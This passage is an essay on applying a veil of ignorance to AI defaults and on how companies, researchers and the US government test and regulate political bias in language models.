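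The two methods therefore work well together, and Rawls used both. A group could choose a rule behind a veil, and then people on each side could ask, with the veil removed, whether their own convictions support it. If conservatives chose the prioritarian principle behind the veil but could find no conservative reason for it afterwards, that would suggest their agreement was unlikely to last. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly lists hypothetical choice alongside democratic deliberation and other ways to weigh people's claims fairly.

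### Sharing out tutoring and answering a question about abortion

The veil is best suited to defaults that share out help, time or access. Suppose a school has 600 hours of AI tutoring for 100 struggling pupils and 100 strong ones. An hour raises a struggling pupil's test score by one point and a strong pupil's by two. Each struggling pupil needs four more points to pass.

| Default | Gain per struggling pupil | Gain per strong pupil | Average gain |
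|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling pupils first | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Help everyone pass, then raise the average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest total gain | 0 | 12 | 6 |

A veil can hide from parents how well their own child is doing, which is the fact most likely to bias them. Left-wing and right-wing parents might still choose differently, for instance because they disagree about whether struggling pupils try hard enough. But they are answering the same question, and each can imagine being the parent who loses. If most parents on both sides choose the second default, the school can defend it to parents of either kind of pupil without appealing to anyone's politics.

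Suppose a woman who is ten weeks pregnant asks an AI assistant whether an abortion would be wrong. Mary believes that a fetus has the same right to life as a child, and Jo believes that it doesn't. An experimenter can ask them to choose the assistant's answer without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, male or female, pregnant or not. But hiding these facts doesn't affect the reasons for either belief. Mary would add the fetus to the list of positions that a person behind the veil might occupy. Jo would reply that no person occupies that position, so the experimenter can't draw up the list without taking a side.

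Immigration differs slightly, because citizenship is clearly a position that a veil could hide. The political theorist Joseph Carens argued in 1987 that people who did not know their country of birth would choose largely open borders. Someone who thinks citizenship gives a nation greater obligations to its own members will object to hiding it. The disagreement about immigration thus becomes a disagreement about what the veil should hide.

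Gabriel's 2020 version of the veil also hides people's moral beliefs. Mary and Jo could use it to decide how an assistant should treat people who hold each view on abortion, but not whether abortion is wrong. Neither would want to risk an assistant that misrepresented or lectured her, so both might choose one that explains the main views accurately. Here, a person's moral view is one of the positions she might turn out to occupy, although no experimenter can make people forget their moral views.

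Some evidence suggests that a default of balanced responses would lose little approval from either side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measured how far liberals and conservatives approved of AI responses. Balanced responses lost some approval, but less than 10% on each side when averaged across all the issues. This average can hide strong objections on a particular issue. On abortion, for example, one person may think that an assistant that gives both views has failed to oppose a killing, while another may think that it has treated a woman's right as optional.

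On morally controversial questions, agreement may be the wrong aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes aligning AI with standards people can agree on fairly and impartially, and considers the worry that they may reach no such agreement. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three current methods (crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and giving a model a written constitution) and concludes that none gives morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that an assistant should keep real conflicts of values visible and not simply echo the user's opinion. People who disagree about abortion might accept this approach as a fair way to handle their disagreement, but their acceptance would not make any particular answer legitimate.

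### Whether aligned models must lean left

Even when the veil suits the question, it may produce a rule that people associate with one party. Someone who distrusts the developer may then reasonably suspect the procedure. Suppose she thinks at first that there is a 20% chance that the developer has rigged its procedures in favour of the left. She expects a rigged procedure to produce a left-leaning rule 95% of the time and a fair one to do so half the time. After seeing one left-leaning rule, she should put the chance of rigging at 32%:

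(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.32

After five such rules in a row, the sceptic should put it at 86%. A person on the left who expects fair procedures to favour the worst-off nearly every time would learn almost nothing from the same five rules. Both responses are sensible given what each person already believes, so a developer can't win the sceptic over just by announcing more results, but it could let her help run the procedure.

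Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that making models helpful, harmless and honest, as developers commonly aim to do, unavoidably makes them lean left. He believes that avoiding harm, hate speech and exclusion means adopting moral assumptions more common on the left, and that honesty requires models to reject claims more common on the far right, such as denials of climate change. In his view, researchers who treat this lean as a defect are therefore arguing against alignment itself.

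Hagendorff's point about honesty is strong where the facts are clear. A model should not become less accurate about vaccines to please a political party. But his argument about harm assumes answers to questions that divide left and right. Mary thinks abortion is among the gravest harms, so a model that put avoiding harm first by her standards would not give liberal answers about it. He also writes that current work on alignment doesn't consider values such as authority and sacredness. Developers made that choice and could have chosen otherwise, so it is weak support for inevitability.

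The political lean of AI defaults also varies more across issues and models than we would expect if it were unavoidable. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* reports that liberals liked the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did. But on school vouchers and whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' defaults were more popular with conservatives. Grok's defaults were closer to the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income, and closer to the conservative side on deportation and taxes on the wealthy.

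Hagendorff and Gabriel disagree most deeply about what could justify a political lean in AI defaults. Hagendorff defends left-leaning defaults because he thinks they embody better ethical standards. Gabriel (2020) argues that, in a society where people reasonably disagree, being right does not entitle a designer to impose a morality on everyone else. Hagendorff could therefore be right about ethics and still have given conservatives no reason to accept the defaults as legitimate.

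For *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues asked seven language models to rank five moral concerns that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others use to compare liberals and conservatives: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All seven put care first and fairness second. On twelve questionnaires about political ideology, the models' answers were on average 13% more liberal than their own estimates of a typical American's answers, although Gemini had no measurable lean. Neuman and colleagues offer a more conciliatory interpretation of this tilt, suggesting that it resembles a choice behind Rawls's veil. They reason that a language model has no class, gender or ethnicity of its own, so it tends to answer in terms of what would be best for everyone.

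Their own data count against this explanation. They compared a base version of Meta's Llama model, trained only to predict text, with a version Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned version's answers were 11% more liberal on average. The base version has no class or gender either, so if the lack of an identity caused the tilt, both versions should show it equally. However, most of the 11% difference comes from one questionnaire, about sexism, and the other eleven give a difference of only about 3%.

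A defender could reply that a base model imitates whoever might have written the text, so only fine-tuning gives it an impersonal point of view. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes ways to test this. Researchers could describe the incomes and opportunities of invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, and then replace the invented names with those of familiar groups. If the model then treats the groups differently, it is relying on learned associations and not on who is worst off. Researchers could also make a historically dominant group the poorer one and see whether the model favours it.

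A model that passed these tests would still be more like an impartial spectator than a person behind a veil, because it has no stake in the outcome. It would not have agreed to anything on anyone's behalf. Neuman accepts that language models cannot make a distribution legitimate by recommending it. He also warns that calling a model's liberal answers unbiased would make one moral tradition the neutral standard for judging the others.

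### Conservative and libertarian replies

A conservative may object to the veil itself, whatever rule people choose behind it. Neuman describes a related criticism from communitarian philosophers such as Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre, who think Rawls separates people from the attachments that make them who they are. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to take a better job far away while his father is ill. An assistant that considers only care and fairness might weigh the costs and benefits for everyone. To a conservative, the fact that this is his father may nearly settle the question, and a veil that hides whose son he is would remove his most important reason for deciding.

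Conservatives also have a reason to prefer inherited rules to newly designed ones. Edmund Burke argued in 1790 that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have learned over centuries. On this view, a choice made in a short online game deserves little weight against long-established practice, even if every participant agrees on it.

A Rawlsian can reply that people behind the veil know they will have parents, countries and perhaps a religion, though not which ones, so they could choose a default that takes such ties seriously. But they would choose it because it serves people's interests in general. That reason leaves out what matters to a conservative who thinks that duties to parents or to God bind us whether or not they serve our interests.

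Libertarians object that the veil hides how people came to own what they have. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) summarises the philosopher Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, which holds that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly, received them through just transfers, or got them as redress for past injustice. In the fruit harvest, a libertarian would first ask who owns the helper. If Dan built it or paid for it, the libertarian would say that its ten hours belong to him and that a vote by people who do not know this has no authority over those hours. Nobody owned the assistant in DeepMind's game, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing whether ownership would change people's choices. A Rawlsian would reply that Dan's claim depends on property rules, and that people need a fair way to choose those rules too.

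A libertarian might also deny that AI needs a common default. If companies offer assistants with different values and customers can choose among them, customers' actual consent could replace hypothetical agreement behind the veil. Gabriel (2022) considers a similar worry, that demanding public justification leaves too little room for private experiment, and replies that freedom also requires protection from technology that others impose. The strength of the libertarian argument depends on whether people can switch systems. A person who dislikes the politics of her writing assistant can use another one, but a person applying for welfare can't choose which system assesses her claim.

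## How AI developers and governments now seek acceptance across political lines

People who can't choose which AI system assesses their welfare claim must accept its defaults, and most people who can choose an assistant probably never change its settings. No AI company appears to have used a veil of ignorance to choose the defaults of a released product. In 2025 and 2026, developers and governments instead tested whether models treat left and right alike, banned partisan design in AI that government buys, asked the public for principles, and looked for statements that opposed groups both support. In all of these methods, the people who choose or judge know their own position and politics.

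### How OpenAI and Anthropic score political answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mild and an emotionally charged liberal question, and a mild and an emotionally charged conservative question. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

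One of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 thinking, then scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. That may reflect a political lean in the models, but the two charged questions on a topic are not exact counterparts, so the liberal ones may have been more provocative.

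OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. This figure looks more impressive than it is because most responses have nothing to do with politics. According to Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026), Anthropic found that 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concern politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, up to about one in 575 of its political responses could show bias. That is still rare, assuming OpenAI's grader classifies bias correctly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that October, refers to the 2025 test but gives no newer score.

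Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to opposed requests, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. For example, a model might have to argue for the Democrats' health-care policy and then for the Republicans'. A grader, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the model helped equally well with both. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low on even-handedness. The grader also records whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

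Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%) scored similarly, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The conditions were not equal, because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), which told it to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

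Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. In Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In October the company reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models.

Neither company breaks its scores down by the judges' politics, because the judges are AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of Anthropic's even-handedness ratings, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The models' closer agreement makes the test repeatable, but both could apply the same mistaken standard of fairness. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which used 250 prompts, GPT-5 also sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

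Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that people on that side would recognise and support. Only they can confirm that Claude has succeeded.

### Different tests of the same companies' models

*The Washington Post* tested the political slant of six models in June 2026 and got very different results. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), the newspaper asked more than two dozen political questions with personalisation switched off and requested 30-word answers. Journalists then judged whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The table compares figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026) with Anthropic's 2025 scores for earlier models from the same companies.

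| Company | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test | Only left-leaning arguments, *Post* test | Only right-leaning arguments, *Post* test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 3% |

Both sets of results could be right. A model can write equally good essays for and against higher taxes on the rich when different users ask for them, yet may simply answer yes when another user asks whether taxes should rise. Anthropic's test mostly measures how a model responds to users who have already taken a side. The *Post* measured what a model offers users who have not, which is closer to an AI default.

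The *Post* test also has limits. A 30-word answer leaves little room to present both sides, although Gemini did so 93% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 questions. If so, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 43% is roughly 27% to 61%.

Results also depend on the country and the task. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Researchers compared the texts with the positions of the parties in that autumn's election. The models favoured no party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, though OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the *Post* test. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

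Anthropic also invited outside organisations to examine Claude, and Financial Express reports two criticisms that Anthropic's own scores had not revealed. The Foundation for American Innovation found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the 94% score, was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. The Future of Free Speech and the Collective Intelligence Project found that Claude sometimes added unrequested opposing arguments, for example in an email supporting a cause. Anthropic's test counts acknowledging opposing arguments as a sign of balance, but a user who wants help with her campaign may see it as interference.

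A single score is also valid only if everyone gets the same default. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which 160 American ChatGPT users each asked the same election questions in the last days before the midterm elections, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which were personalised.

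With memory on, ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by about 0.1 standard deviations. It recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. Switching memory off works a little like the screen in a blind orchestra audition, because it withholds information that might bias the assistant. A veil of ignorance instead withholds information from the people choosing how the assistant should behave.

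### How Democrats and Republicans rate the answers

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers by 24 models to 30 political questions, and collected 180,126 judgements. The respondents saw nearly all of the models as leaning left. Many Democrats agreed, so Republican hostility to technology companies can't fully explain the result.

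The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers were more ambivalent, survey respondents saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A developer can therefore reduce perceived slant with an instruction, without retraining the model. This fits the finding in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that balanced answers lose little approval on either side.

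Perceived slant still can't be the only standard. If one party's supporters hold a false belief about vaccines, an accurate answer will seem slanted to them, and a model could earn a better rating by being vague. Ratings work better for questions about values. Hall told the *Post* that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts.

People can prefer an AI system's answer without trusting the system. In The Western Journal's account of the *Post* investigation, Westwood says that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral and that both keep it "at arm's length from their votes".

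### Federal rules on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy. In a December memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to carry out the order (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the order's two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

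Every new contract for a language model must include these principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Where feasible, they should also amend existing contracts before extending them. Sellers must provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, including the results of tests that pair politically opposed prompts. It can cancel the contract if a seller refuses to fix a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

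The rules set no minimum score and do not require anyone to ask people on the left and right what they think of the answers. They withhold no information from the officials who apply them. They also do not specify whether a principle for allocating help, such as the prioritarian principle, counts as an ideological judgement.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the aim but doubts that the rules will achieve it. Sellers can evaluate their own models, complaints usually go to the seller rather than the government, and the words "to the extent practicable" let large existing contracts escape review. Her main example is Grok. She and other campaigners told the budget office that the model had produced Holocaust denial talking points and conspiracy theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa, yet the government continued to expand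 its use.

Another difficulty is that the order gives examples of bias from only one side. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideologies that models must not incorporate. According to Világgazdaság, Republican politicians accuse chatbots of bias, while Democrats fear that regulation will tilt chatbots to the right. A ban on partisan AI might appeal to both parties if neither knew who would enforce it, but everybody knew which administration would decide what counts as neutral.

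The details for contractors were still changing in 2026. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a March draft by the General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, that would have required contractors to make commercial efforts to keep their AI neutral and nonpartisan. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency published a substantially revised clause in June after strong objections from industry. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) was among those still commenting in August.

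### Asking the public to write or rank principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The organisers chose the sample to resemble the country in age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with one another's proposals. The organisers kept statements with broad support and trained a small model on them. Polis divided participants into two groups by their votes on the statements, not by party, so the exercise measured agreement between those groups but did not directly measure a left–right gap.

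*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, a 2024 paper by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, describes an experiment with 500 Americans that used deliberately divisive cases, including advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what should guide the answer and summarised this as a value. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another in that situation, and the researchers combined the judgements into a network showing which values most people considered wisest. They also asked participants whether they accepted the outcome.

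Afterwards, 89% of participants thought the result was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. This is some of the best evidence that people will accept an AI principle they did not choose. But the figure is for all participants together, and approval could be much lower among people on the losing side of a particular case. Participants also answered immediately, before any product had used the result.

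In 2025, OpenAI ran a larger exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed some passages and kept others that participants had disagreed with, so the public's role was advisory. The exercise mainly compared the public's views with OpenAI's, not the left's with the right's. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* also mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These sessions can reveal complaints but have no rule for combining opposed views.

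The survey by Mitic and colleagues compared political groups and found no significant link between political identity and the value a person put first. If that result holds elsewhere, people may find it easy to agree on general principles across party lines. Applying those principles is harder, since two people who both rank fairness first can still disagree about who should get the assistant's ten hours.

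### Selecting statements that opposed groups both support

When one group is larger than another, a simple majority vote lets it decide everything. Polis offers a different rule, which Anthropic used in its 2023 exercise. It calculates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. (It also adds one to the number who agree and two to the number who voted, so that a group of two people who both agree counts as 75% and not as 100%.)

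Suppose 700 people belong to group A and 300 to group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off first | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.29 |
| Guarantee everyone a minimum | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Give accurate information | 98% | 96% | 97.4% | 0.94 |

A majority vote ranks the first statement above the second, but the product reverses their order because most of group B rejects the first. The method's weakness is that the third statement ranks far above the other two under either rule, yet doesn't help decide who should get scarce tutoring or medical care.

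The result also depends on how the software forms the groups. Suppose it separates people who like new technology from people who distrust it, and each group is half left-wing and half right-wing. If 95% of the left and 30% of the right in each group agree that the worst-off should be helped first, that statement will have 62.5% support in both groups. It will then appear to have support from both sides, although most people on the right oppose it.

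The social network X uses a related method for Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and rate. X does not ask raters for their party. Its software estimates their viewpoints from past ratings with a model that is roughly:

Rating = average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X decides whether to show a note mainly by how helpful raters find it after adjusting for their viewpoints. If 90% of raters on one side and 30% on the other find a note helpful, X's model treats the difference as an effect of viewpoint and scores the note at the midpoint, 60%. A note that 65% of each side finds helpful scores higher, even if four-fifths of the raters belong to the first side and the first note therefore has the higher simple average, 78% to 65%. In 2025 X began to let AI systems draft notes, but human raters still decide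 which ones appear.

Some evidence suggests that people on both sides accept the results. In a 2024 experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs found that people across the political spectrum trusted community notes more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. That extra trust may come more from the explanation in a note than from how X selected it. A procedure that requires agreement between viewpoints can still produce lopsided results. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand reported in 2025 that notes had flagged more posts by Republicans than by Democrats, which a Republican could take as evidence of bias and a Democrat as evidence that Republicans spread more falsehoods.

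DeepMind has tried to generate statements of common ground instead of selecting them. In a 2024 study in *Science*, its "Habermas Machine" was given the opinions of small groups in Britain and drafted statements for each group. It predicted how each member would rank the drafts, then combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked election. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

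### What a veil would add

These methods each remove a different source of unfairness, so a good result from one does not make the others unnecessary.

| Method | What it controls for | Default it suits | Evidence that opponents accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Unequal treatment of opposed requests | Answers on political topics | None, because AI models do the grading |
| Federal rules | Deliberate partisan design | Models that agencies buy | None, and each party suspects the other |
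| Public input | The developer's own preferences | General principles | 89% called one result fair, with both sides combined |
| Selection across groups | The larger group outvoting the smaller | Short statements and corrections | People across the spectrum trusted notes more than warnings |
| Ratings by party | The researcher's own idea of neutrality | Wording of political answers | Neutral wording modestly raised Republicans' interest |
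| Position-only veil | Knowledge of one's own position | Sharing out help, time or access | Two-thirds kept the prioritarian principle in DeepMind's second study, with both sides combined |

A veil of ignorance would help least with wording answers on subjects such as abortion, where people's disagreements don't come from their positions in society. Company tests and ratings by party suit that task better, particularly if the companies let people from both parties do some of the grading.

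For rules that share out help, though, agreement between the parties can hide conflict within each of them. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans have dense fields in the harvesting game, and everyone votes for the principle that benefits them. The maximising principle gets 60% in both parties, for a product of 0.36, and the prioritarian principle gets 40% in both, for a product of 0.16. Selecting principles by their support in both parties would make the maximising principle look like common ground, and the 40% with sparse fields would lose, as they would in a simple majority vote without a veil.

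A vote behind a veil has the opposite weakness, because the larger political side can outvote the smaller one. If 700 people on the left and 300 on the right choose behind a veil, and 90% of the left but only 30% of the right pick the prioritarian principle, it wins with 72% of the vote even though most of the right opposes it. Counting each side separately would reveal this. A developer could therefore ask people to choose a rule behind a veil and adopt it only if a majority of each side chose it. This would protect both the people with sparse fields and the smaller political side.
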